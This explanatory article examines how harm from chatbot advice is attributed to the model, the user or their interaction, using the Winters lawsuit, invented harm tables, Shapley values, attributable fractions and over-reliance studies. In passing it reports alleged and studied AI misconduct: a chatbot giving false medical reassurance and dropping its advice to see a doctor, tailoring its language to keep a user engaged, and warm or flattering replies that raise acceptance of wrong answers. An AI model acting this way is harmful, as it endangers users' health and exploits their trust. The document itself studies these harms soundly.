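# Attributing harm to an AI model, its user, or the interaction between them

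## What it means to attribute a harm to a model, a user or both

In AI safety research, attributing a harm means deciding whether it came from the AI model that produced an answer, the person who acted on it, or the particular combination of the two. The question comes up whenever someone is worse off after using a chatbot. The answer matters in practice because each attribution calls for a different safety test and a different remedy.

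A lawsuit filed in California in July 2026 alleges that a man nearly died after following a chatbot's medical advice. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, says that OpenAI's model GPT-4o recommended that he stay home and limit his movement, according to *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, the model replied that it was probably nothing dangerous. A day later he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs that nearly killed him. The complaint says his lack of movement probably caused it. These claims remain allegations. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the matter.

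Attributing a harm to the model implies that the same advice would have hurt most people who asked for it. Testing the model is then enough. Doctors can grade its answers, and a model that fails can be repaired or withdrawn. The Winters complaint leans toward this view. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports the complaint's argument that ChatGPT had crossed from giving information into practising medicine without a licence.

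Attributing the harm to the user instead means that this person would have come to harm with almost any chatbot, perhaps through over-reliance, which means relying on an AI more than its abilities warrant. The remedy is then to educate users or screen out those at risk. OpenAI took a similar position after a 60-year-old man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and poisoned himself with sodium bromide. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that a spokesperson pointed to the terms of use, which say users should not treat the output as their sole source. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues more sympathetically that the public needs to be taught how to use commercial AI tools, although the title identifies the conversation as the weak link, rather than the patient.

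The remaining possibility is that the harm comes from the combination of model and user. The model does little damage with most people, and the person does well enough with most models, but harm occurs when this person uses this model. Testing either alone would miss it, so they have to be tested together.

The *model* is the trained AI. The *system* is what a user interacts with, which includes the model and its instructions, memory, interface and safeguards. Winters has asked the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help, and OpenAI could do this by changing the system without changing the model. A *dyad* is one user and one system studied as a unit.

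*Static evaluation* scores a model's responses to fixed inputs, without following a developing conversation or its effect on a user. Most published checks of chatbots' health advice are static. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The answers steered people towards potentially misleading material from private clinics. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". Neither result shows how many people would have acted on the bad answers. *Interactive evaluation* tests a model over whole conversations, with real users or with *simulated users* (AIs instructed to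 play a person of a given kind), and measures the effect on the user where possible.

### The case against testing models alone

In the position paper *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024; final version published in 2025), Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues make three criticisms of static tests. They use "interaction" to mean exchanges between a person and a machine, not the statistical effect defined later.

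They first argue that static tests ignore time. They imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety check, yet the student's decisions and emotional dependence drift in a worrying direction. Small biases can add up, attachment can grow out of warmth that looks harmless in any one message, and some behaviours appear only after several turns. In the Winters complaint, for example, early replies reportedly told him to consult a medical professional, but later ones dropped the advice. A tester who asked a single question in a new session could easily have seen only the sound early answer and passed the model.

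They also object that static tests assume one universal user. Researchers or paid crowdworkers typically write the test prompts, whereas real users differ in expertise, background and state of mind. Models also adjust to those differences. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which models changed which dangerous requests they refused depending on who seemed to be asking, and responded with more toxicity to African American English than to Standard American English. Winters alleges that ChatGPT tailored its responses to him by drawing on the language of Christian ministry, and that this kept him engaged.

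The last criticism is that the tests measure a model's output rather than its effect on people. Finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that the reply changed anyone's decision. This hardly matters for toxic or illegal content, where the paper accepts static tests because classifying the text is enough. But when the harm lies in what happens to the reader, such as putting off professional help while relying on an empathetic chatbot, classifying the text does not establish whether the harm occurred.

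They instead want tests that use realistic scenarios and measure what users come to believe, feel and do. Every way of measuring this has problems. Experiments with live participants are expensive and somewhat artificial. Chat logs are realistic, but companies rarely share them, and they may not be enough to establish cause and effect. Simulated users are cheap and can be safely exposed to harm, but they can understate the differences within the groups they are supposed to represent.

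According to the paper, once an experiment with people has linked a pattern in a model's output to a human outcome, evaluators can look for that pattern with an efficient static test. The paper's objection is therefore limited to static tests that nobody has checked against people.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence behind the concession. It presents AnthroBench, an automated test that counts 14 behaviours that may lead people to see a chatbot as human, such as claiming feelings or a body. A simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024, and a panel of three models labelled the replies. One of the three was also among the four being tested. The researchers then had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of the same model,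 one prompted to show these behaviours often and the other rarely. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, against 3.25 for the second, and were more likely to describe it in writing as a human.

The automated score did correspond to how human people perceived the chatbot to be, but that perception is at most a step towards harm. The experiment also compared two versions of one model that were designed to contrast, which is easier than ranking four rival models correctly. The study also found that for nine of the 14 behaviours, half or more of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. A simpler test derived from the study would therefore have to score later replies as well, or it would miss much of what the human experiment validated.

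None of the three criticisms alone shows that static tests lead people to choose the wrong model. Long conversations might make every model worse by a similar amount, and trusting users might fare worse with all of them. Whether the choice of model changes depends on how the harm is spread across models and users, which is easier to work out with numbers.

### An invented example

The made-up figures below show the harms per 1,000 conversations with three models, for careful users, who check what a chatbot tells them, and trusting users, who do not.

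| Model | Careful users | Trusting users | Average, if the groups are equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

A *main effect* is the average difference one factor makes across all levels of the other factors. Switching from model A to model B raises the average from 6 to 12 harms per 1,000 conversations, so the main effect of that switch is 6. Averaged over the three models, careful users suffer 4 harms per 1,000 conversations and trusting users suffer 11, so the main effect of the kind of user is 7.

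An *interaction effect* is how much the effect of one factor depends on another. Switching from model A to model B adds 2 harms among careful users and 10 among trusting users, so the interaction effect is the difference, 8.

Moving from A to C adds 4 harms for careful users and removes 7 for trusting ones. This is a *crossover*, an interaction effect that reverses the models' safety ranking between groups of users. Here, A is safer for careful users and C is safer for trusting ones. For example, C might be a model that tells almost everyone to see a doctor. Trusting users would go, but careful users would tire of a warning that comes with every answer and ignore it even when it is right.

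The difference between a plain interaction effect and a crossover matters because whether a plain interaction appears can depend on whether harms are compared by differences or ratios. B doubles the harm for both careful and trusting users, so comparing ratios shows no interaction between A and B. VanderWeele and Knol (2018), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, treat these as two scales, additive and multiplicative. An interaction can be positive on one scale and negative on the other. The course notes *Interaction 2023* give an example in which the risk of an outcome is 2% with neither of two factors, 5% with one, 7% with the other and 12% with both. Adding the separate increases gives an expected risk of 10%, so the actual risk with both factors is higher than expected. Multiplying the separate ratios gives an expected risk of 17.5%, so the actual risk is lower than expected. The notes add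 that if both factors have any effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales.

Reporting that "model and user interact" is therefore not very informative unless the report also states the scale. The additive scale is usually more useful for safety decisions, because differences show how many more people are harmed. A crossover, where the ranking of the models reverses between groups of users, appears whether one subtracts or divides. For example, C produces three times as much harm as A among careful users but three tenths as much among trusting users.

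The table also shows that the effect of educating users depends on the model. If a course could turn trusting users into careful ones, it would cut their harms from 10 to 2 with model A and from 20 to 4 with model B, but double them from 3 to 6 with model C. So even calling a harm "the user's" involves an assumption about which model the user has.

### When a static test is enough

A static test is enough for choosing between models as long as the models rank in the same order for all relevant users and the test scores track that order.

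Models A and B meet the ranking condition because A is safer for both careful and trusting users. A tester can therefore choose between them without involving users, provided the test gives A the better score. The score does not have to estimate the number of harms or reflect how much worse B is for trusting users, so even a crude test can be sufficient when the interaction effect is large. Evidence is needed to determine whether actual static scores rank models correctly.

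No single score can rank models A and C, because which one is safer depends on the user. A buyer can choose by total harm, but this requires knowing who the users are. If a share *p* of conversations involves trusting users, model A causes 2 + 8*p* harms per 1,000 conversations and model C causes 6 − 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 4/11, or about 36%. A service where one conversation in five involves a trusting user should prefer A (3.6 harms against 5.4), and a service where half do should prefer C (4.5 against 6). A static score would be the same for both services, so it would mislead one of them. Choosing by the total also means accepting more harm to one group of users in exchange for less to the other, which the score does not show.

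Ibrahim and colleagues' criticism of the universal user concerns whether a single ranking exists, while their criticisms about time and measuring outputs concern whether the score tracks that ranking. A model that deteriorates equally with every kind of user over a long conversation may well call for interactive testing, even though there is no interaction effect.

Declaring one model safe is harder than choosing between two, because it requires knowing the rate of harm as well as the ranking. Suppose a regulator tolerates 5 harms per 1,000 conversations in any group of users. Model A causes less harm than B in every group, but both exceed the limit for trusting users, A with 10 and B with 20. Model C has the lowest average when the groups are the same size, but it also exceeds the limit, with 6 for careful users. A static test that ranked A and B perfectly would not show that either exceeds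 the limit.

In real data, too, models can keep much the same ranking while their failure rates change, at least where researchers have counted outputs. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested models against rules meant to stop them encouraging harmful intimacy, dependence or prolonged use. They scored replies to opening messages, and then replies at every turn of longer recorded conversations. Across the 15 models that went through both tests, the two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. The share of cases with at least one broken rule was higher in the longer conversations for every model. Grok-4.7, the best performer in both settings, broke at least one rule on 32% of opening messages and in 39% of the longer conversations, partly because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to break one. Some models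 changed rank considerably, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from sixth place to 14th. Huang and colleagues treat a broken rule as a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, and they did not measure harm to anyone. Their longer conversations replay messages that people once wrote to ChatGPT, so the recorded users cannot react to a newer model's replies, and even this part of the test is static by the definition above.

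## Whether a harm that needs both model and user can be charged to one

A chatbot harms no one until someone uses it, which may suggest that no test of a model alone could show that it is safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety can't be answered without specifying the context in which people will use it.

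Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open a file. The malicious part is the file, which the model is never given, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation raises the same problem, because someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

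Safety engineers in older industries also start from the context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models typically covers factors that aren't specific to one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

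Applied to a person who came to harm by following a chatbot's advice, the argument would run as follows:

1. The harm needs a user who acts on the advice, in some context, as well as a model that gives it.
2. Facts about the model alone do not settle anything that also needs a user and a context.
3. So no test of the model alone settles whether it is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not take the argument this far. Their essay is mainly about misuse. They exclude harms from over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, for which they say studying models makes sense. They also accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, are bad regardless of how they are used.

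Bad advice differs from phishing in what the user shows the model. A phisher withholds the harmful part, whereas Winters says he asked ChatGPT about the tenderness in his groin and got a reassuring answer. A doctor could assess that exchange without knowing what Winters did next.

The extended argument therefore needs its own support. The claim that bad advice needs a user to cause harm is close to true, because a wrong answer that nobody acts on does no damage. It is much less clear that a model can never determine an outcome that also depends on a user.

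### Fragile glass, peanuts and keys

A glass vase is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* opens with this example and notes that the conditions may never come about. A manufacturer can find out how fragile a batch of vases is by dropping a few on almost any hard floor. Breaking a vase takes a blow, but its fragility depends only on the vase. By the same reasoning, a model could be dangerous before anyone uses it.

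The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, sets out McKitrick's test, which counts a disposition as extrinsic if a perfect duplicate of the object could lack it somewhere else. For example, a key that opens a certain door can no longer do so if someone changes the lock, although the key itself is the same. A city that bombers could destroy stops being vulnerable once a perfect defence system outside it shoots down every plane.

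Park rejects both examples. A vase is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. By the same standard, the key can still open the door, because it would do so if someone put the old lock back. Likewise, the city would still burn if its defences failed. For Park, the key's disposition comes entirely from its shape and solidity, and the city's from what it is made of.

Much of this disagreement depends on how one describes the disposition. If a locksmith changes the lock at number 12, the key still "opens locks of this pattern" but no longer "opens the front door of number 12". Park's argument fits the description that names a pattern, and McKitrick's fits the one that names a particular door.

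Testing a poison, a peanut or a key requires different amounts of knowledge about what it will act on. Cyanide kills almost anyone who swallows enough of it, so a toxicologist can label the bottle without knowing who might drink from it. A peanut is safe for most people but can kill someone with a severe allergy. Every peanut contains the proteins that trigger the reaction, and a laboratory can detect them before anyone eats it, but it knows which proteins to look for because doctors first studied people who reacted. A key requires even more outside knowledge, since nobody can tell which door it opens without the lock or a record of the lock's pattern.

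Chatbots can resemble any of these. A model that gave nearly everyone dangerous advice would be like cyanide, but the three models in the invented example are more like peanuts. Per 1,000 conversations with each kind of user, model A causes 2 harms among careful users and 10 among trusting users, B causes 4 and 20, and C causes 6 and 3. Model A's rate of 10 with trusting users holds even if no trusting person ever opens it. Its average rate of 6 holds only while the two groups are the same size, and an exact copy of A on a service for careful users would cause 2 per 1,000. Only the rate for a stated kind of user therefore passes McKitrick's duplicate test.

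A model may be disposed to mislead people who do not check its answers, and such people are disposed to be misled by it. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) takes from the philosopher C. B. Martin the idea that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce the response jointly. The harm can therefore be called a disposition of the model and also a disposition of the user, so neither description decides which of them to charge with it.

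McKitrick's defended city also has a counterpart in AI. If a company puts a filter around a model to catch bad medical answers, the system may be safe even though the model is as dangerous as before. A hospital that buys the system gets the filter, but a developer who downloads the bare model does not. McKitrick's point that the defended city is safe matters to the hospital, while Park's point that the city would burn if the defences failed matters to the developer.

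A test of the model can show how it would affect a specified kind of user if the testers already know which outputs hurt such people, so the claim that no test of the model can settle safety is too strong. Testers will usually have to study users to learn which outputs hurt them, as doctors had to study people to learn that peanuts hurt some of them. To predict how many people a service will harm, testers also need to know who uses it.

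*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends the phrase "model property" in a more practical sense. It argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or the setting, so a blanket statement that excludes either is unhelpful. This helps in deciding where to apply a remedy, but it does not identify the cause of a harm. For example, severe reactions to peanuts depend on the eater's immune system, but a food company can still prevent many of them by labelling the jar.

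### Dividing the harm into shares

If the model and the user both cause a harm, it is difficult to say how much each contributed, as models A and B show. A careful user of A faces 2 harms per 1,000 conversations and a trusting user of B faces 20, an excess of 18. Suppose that trusting users would fare exactly like careful ones if they checked what they read. The model's contribution to the excess then depends on whether the model or the user's behavior changes first.

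| Order of the changes | Added by switching from A to B | Added by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 2 (from 2 to 4) | 16 (from 4 to 20) |
| Trust first | 10 (from 10 to 20) | 8 (from 2 to 10) |
| Average of the two orders | 6 | 12 |

The bottom row is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result by averaging each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could be added. It assigns 6 of the 18 harms (33%) to the model and 12 (67%) to the user's trust. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses this kind of calculation to analyse how courts divide damages among several wrongdoers.

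The 33% looks more objective than it is. Switching the model alone adds 2 harms and trust alone adds 8. The other 8 appear only when the two are combined, and the Shapley value splits them equally. Nothing in the harm figures justifies an equal split over a three-to-one split. Depending on the split, the model's contribution ranges from 2 to 10 harms, or 11% to 56% of the excess.

The model's share also depends on the alternative to B. If the alternative is C, the starting point is a careful user of C, who faces 6 harms, and the excess is 14. Switching from C to B before adding trust removes 2 harms, while switching afterwards adds 17. The average effect is 7.5 additional harms, so the model's share rises to 54%, even though neither B nor its users have changed.

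Another approach is to ask what share of the harm would disappear if one cause were removed. Epidemiologists call this share an *attributable fraction*. Replacing B with A would cut trusting users' harms from 20 to 10, so 50% are attributable to the model's fault. Teaching the users to check answers would cut them from 20 to 4, so 80% are attributable to trust. The two figures add up to 130% because both include the 8 harms that either remedy alone would prevent. Doing both would leave 2 harms, a reduction of 90%.

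Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give a medical version with hypothetical cancer rates. Out of 100,000 people followed for a year, 1 develops head and neck cancer if they neither smoke nor drink, 3 if they only drink, 4 if they only smoke and 12 if they do both. Among people who do both, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol, which adds up to 142%. The total has no upper limit as more causes are included. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes that some researchers still dispute whether the fractions from a single statistical model may total more than 100%. The dispute is partly about what the fractions are for. A total above 100% makes no sense if they divide up responsibility, but it can be correct if each fraction measures how many cases would be prevented by removing one cause.

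Rothman and Greenland also describe the mistake of assuming that every case has only one cause, which companies and their critics could easily repeat. In the 1970s, US government scientists proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some opponents replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much cancer that little was left for work. In the same way, an AI company could show that 80% of the harms would disappear if users checked its model's answers, and conclude that the model was responsible for at most 20%. That conclusion would be wrong in the example above, where a better model would have prevented half of the harms.

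An attributable fraction also means little without a specified remedy. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, makes this point about deaths from obesity. Persuading people to eat differently and exercise would affect mortality differently than removing fat by liposuction would, so there is no single number of deaths that "eliminating obesity" would prevent. "Fixing the model" is just as vague. Replacing B with A would prevent 50% of the harms to trusting users, but replacing it with C would prevent 85%. Combining C with a course that made the users careful would prevent only 70%, less than either measure alone, because careful users fare worse with C than trusting ones do.

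Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, show that averages do not generally reveal how many individual harms needed both causes. For example, one person might fall ill after either of two exposures, and another only after both. Each exposure alone makes one person ill, and the two together make both ill, so the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. The totals would be the same if one person reacted only to the first exposure and the other only to the second, so a researcher who saw only the totals could not tell whether anyone had needed both.

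The invented figures still limit how many of the 20 harms needed both a worse model and a trusting user, if we assume that neither trust nor the switch from A to B ever protects anyone. The switch adds only 2 harms among careful users, so either change could have been enough by itself for at most 2 of the 20. Between 8 and 10 therefore needed both. For each of those, the model and the user's trust each caused the whole harm.

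### Why a share of the variation is not a share of the cause

Researchers who compare several models and many users often use *analysis of variance* to report the share of the variation in outcomes associated with each factor. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 paper about genes and environments by the biologist Richard Lewontin, reprinted as Lewontin (2006), argues against using this method to divide up causes.

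Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Genes and environments are like mortar and bricks, so it makes no sense to divide a man's height into inches due to each. Analysis of variance replaces this question with one about how far people differ from the average.

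If the two groups are equal in size and A and B each handle half of each group's conversations, the overall average is 9 harms per 1,000 conversations. Model B's average is 12, or 3 above the overall average, and trusting users' average is 15, or 6 above it. Adding both differences to 9 predicts 18 harms for trusting users of B. The actual figure is 20, and the remaining 2 are the interaction. Squaring these deviations and averaging them over the four combinations gives 9 for the model, 36 for the user and 4 for the interaction, out of a total of 49. The model therefore accounts for 18% of the variation and the user for 73%.

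Changing the model can still do a lot of good, since replacing B with A halves the harm in both groups. Lewontin makes the same point about heritability, the share of variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences. Even when heritability is 100%, a simple change in the environment may transform the trait. Rothman and Greenland mention phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that many people regard as purely genetic, although the right diet prevents the intellectual disability it can cause.

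The shares also describe only the population that the researchers studied. If every conversation moved to model B, the model would account for none of the variation, since a factor that is the same for everyone cannot explain differences between people. The total variation would rise from 49 to 64, because B produces a wider gap between careful and trusting users. Lewontin warns against the common belief that holding one cause fixed must reduce the variation.

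Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of poultry develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the cause is diet. Similarly, a company that runs one chatbot for the whole public is likely to find that harm varies with the user, while a clinic that tries several chatbots on similar patients is likely to find that it varies with the model. Even if both were studying the same harm, neither would have measured how much of it the model caused.

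The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability estimates against Lewontin's criticism. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that Lewontin and Sesardic have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes. A company can use a variance share to see where the differences in harm lie among its present users and models, which may help it decide where to look for trouble. But to predict what a new model would do, it would need the harm rates for each combination of model and user, which Lewontin would call the *norm of reaction*.

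Lewontin allows one exception, when the causes add. If switching models changes the number of harms by the same amount for every user, the mix of users does not affect the estimated difference between the models. Finding little interaction in one population does not establish that the causes add, since a narrow range of users can hide an interaction. Lewontin replots an experiment in which Dobzhansky and Spassky measured how well different genetic lines of fruit-fly larvae survived at three temperatures. Many of the plotted curves cross, so the genetic line that survives best at one temperature is often not the best at another.

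The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), asks when it makes sense to divide a single outcome among its causes. It makes sense when gravity and an electrical force act on the same particle, because each force would produce a definite acceleration by itself and the actual acceleration is the sum of the two. But the height of a single corn plant can't be divided between its genes and its environment in this way, because without soil and water the genes would produce no plant at all. This is true even if a table of average heights shows that genes and fertiliser have perfectly additive effects.

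Some harms from chatbots pass Sober's test. Suppose a model gives a taxpayer a wrong rate that costs $300, and the taxpayer separately forgets a form and pays a $200 penalty. Each error would have cost the same without the other, so the model accounts for $300 of the $500. The injury alleged in the Winters case is more like the corn plant, because neither the bad advice nor the user's willingness to follow it would have caused even part of the injury alone.

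### Changing the scale or the users

Comparing ratios instead of differences seems to make it possible to assign shares. Model B causes twice as much harm as model A in both groups, and trust multiplies the harm by five with both models. The tenfold rise from 2 to 20 is therefore 2 times 5, whichever change comes first. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, there is no interaction to divide, and the model accounts for 30% of the rise and trust for 70%.

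However, these are shares of a logarithm, and Pearce and Greenland, too, favour differences when the number of cases matters. Between 8 and 10 of the 20 harms still needed both model and user, even though the ratios show no interaction. A study that reports "no interaction" on a ratio scale has therefore not shown that model and user act separately. Pearce and Greenland recommend publishing the separate and joint effects so that readers can compare them by ratio or by difference.

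B is worse for both groups, and trusting users fare worse with both models. When neither ranking reverses, as here, the numbers in a two-by-two table can be replaced with others in the same order so that the interaction disappears. For example, if 2, 4, 10 and 20 become 0, 1, 2 and 3, switching from A to B adds exactly 1 in both groups.

No such relabelling removes the crossover between A and C. Under any rescaling that keeps larger numbers for larger harms, such as a logarithm or square root, C is still worse than A for careful users and better for trusting ones. The crossover is therefore much stronger evidence that the choice of model should depend on the user than an interaction that appears on only one scale would be.

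Even without a crossover, the size of a model's fault depends on who uses it. If a share *p* of conversations involves trusting users, switching from A to B adds 2 + 8*p* harms per 1,000 conversations. That is 2.8 when the share is a tenth and 9.2 when it is nine tenths. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that a cause's strength depends on how common its partner causes are. The same defect in B could look minor in a trial with medical students and serious after a public launch.

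The mix of users can hide the difference between models A and C from an analysis of variance. Suppose each model handles half of the conversations and 4/11 of the conversations involve trusting users, which makes the two models' averages equal. The analysis then attributes none of the variation to the model, 17% to the user and 83% to the interaction, even though trusting users would be safer with C and other users with A. If the models stay the same but only 5% of conversations involve trusting users, the model's share is 63%, and A is safer on average. At 95%, the model's share is 86%, and C is safer on average.

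### Causal share and blame

These calculations don't measure who deserves blame. Suppose two companies run model B and have the same harm rates. One puts a clear warning beside every medical answer, and its trusting users ignore it. The other advertises its chatbot as a replacement for a doctor. The Shapley shares and attributable fractions are identical, but most people would blame the second company more.

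The company may also be partly responsible for the user's trust. If its system encourages people to stop checking its answers, the harm figures will still list that trust under "user".

People easily confuse causing a harm with being at fault for it. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that people's understanding of norms shapes their judgements about what caused an event. Someone who thinks adults ought to check medical advice may therefore see the user as the cause of an injury, while someone who thinks chatbots ought not to give such advice may blame the model, even if they agree on every figure in the table. In *Proximate Cause Explained*, Knobe and Scott Shapiro argue that when judges ask whether an act was the "proximate" cause of an injury, meaning one close enough to count in law, the question is often deeply normative, even though judges present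 it as purely descriptive.

Peter Vallentyne, in *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010), proposes that people can be partly responsible for an outcome because they partly caused it. Applying this to harms that need both model and user requires a rule for dividing the joint part between them, and the harm rates do not supply one.

Lawyers can separate causation from fault and still calculate each party's share of the damage. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) distinguish dividing damage by causation from dividing it by degree of misconduct. Ferey and Dehez (2016) connect this distinction to a two-step method in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. Under this method, courts apportion damage first by causation and then by responsibility. A weighted version of the Shapley value produces the same result, because it assigns each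 party the harm it would have caused alone and divides the joint harm according to weights.

In the example, the model's maker would be responsible for the 2 harms that the switch to B adds by itself, and the user for the 8 that trust adds by itself. Only the division of the 8 joint harms would depend on fault. If a court put three quarters of the fault on the maker, the maker would be responsible for 2 + 6 = 8 of the 18 excess harms, or 44%. If it put all the fault on the user, the maker would still be responsible for 2. Juries' percentages in injury cases can combine causation and fault in one number, so a jury that finds a company 44% responsible has not necessarily found that its model caused 44% of the harm.

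## Over-reliance as a test case

Over-reliance is a useful test of these ideas because researchers can count both how often a model is wrong and how often people go along with it when it is. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as relying on a language model beyond what its abilities warrant, either by accepting a wrong output or by handing over a decision that the user should have kept. This definition describes a behaviour, so a programmer who pastes in insecure code from a chatbot has over-relied on it, whatever they think of chatbots.

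Trust is an attitude, and people can act against it. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still use its answer because a deadline is an hour away. Dependence is a pattern that builds up over time as a person substitutes the AI for their own judgement and learning. A student who has an accurate chatbot do all the homework may become dependent without ever accepting a wrong answer.

Reasonable delegation is hard to separate from over-reliance. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts this with *cognitive offloading*, where a person hands over a narrow task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. But accepting answers without scrutiny can be sensible. If someone has ten minutes for 20 questions and would get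 12 right alone, while a chatbot gets 18 right, accepting every answer is the best available policy. A researcher who counts accepted errors would still record two cases of over-reliance.

An experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used a model that got almost every question wrong, to try to rule out sensible delegation. The advice still made people less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when they stood to gain from being accurate. Delegating to this model was likely to produce wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't show that participants had reason to think so, since they may have expected it to be as accurate as chatbots are on other questions. Whether they over-relied depends on whether "warrant" refers to what the model can do or to what a user could have known about it.

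On either reading, the definition compares a user's behaviour with a model's abilities, so it is relational, like "too tall for the doorway". A person who accepts every answer relies too much on a model that is right 60% of the time, but perhaps not on one that is right 99% of the time. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI classifier to label 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers and carried on without any visible check after the rest. These figures can't show how much over-reliance there was, because the transcripts don't establish which answers were wrong or whether users checked them elsewhere. A model's benchmark score measures its errors but not how users respond to them.

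Even under a relational definition, evaluators can sometimes test the model and user separately. A carpenter can measure a person and a doorway separately, then compare their heights. Similarly, if people accepted the same share of wrong answers from every model, evaluators could measure errors in one study and acceptance in another. They need to test model and user together when that share varies by model.

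### Model, system and user factors

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues sort the causes of over-reliance into three groups. Model factors include human-like language, flattery and confident wording. System factors include explanations, interface design and deliberate friction, such as an extra click. User factors include limited attention, past experience and cognitive biases. All of these affect reliance by shaping the user's judgement about whether the model is right, whether the user would do better alone, and how serious a mistake would be.

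Warmth is one model factor. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot that got half of them wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. Classing warmth as a model factor is slightly arbitrary, though, because a company can also make a chatbot warm by changing the system's instructions.

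Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on one system factor, feedback, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In one experiment, about 200 students discussed four reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In a fifth conversation, the model always argued against an answer the student had confidently got right. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

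| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Averaged over the two kinds of model, 44% of students switched with feedback and 43% without it, a main effect of 1 percentage point. But feedback made students more likely to believe a false claim from a model with a good record and less likely to believe one from a model with a bad record, an interaction effect of 56 points. Without feedback, the rates for the two kinds of model were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance, so students showed no sign of having learned which model to believe. Most chatbots can't provide such feedback, because people usually ask questions for which nobody has supplied the right answer.

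In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some people always checked and others never did. Shaw and Nave found more cognitive surrender among people with higher trust in AI, lower fluid intelligence and a lower "need for cognition" (enjoyment of effortful thinking). Researchers cannot assign these traits at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

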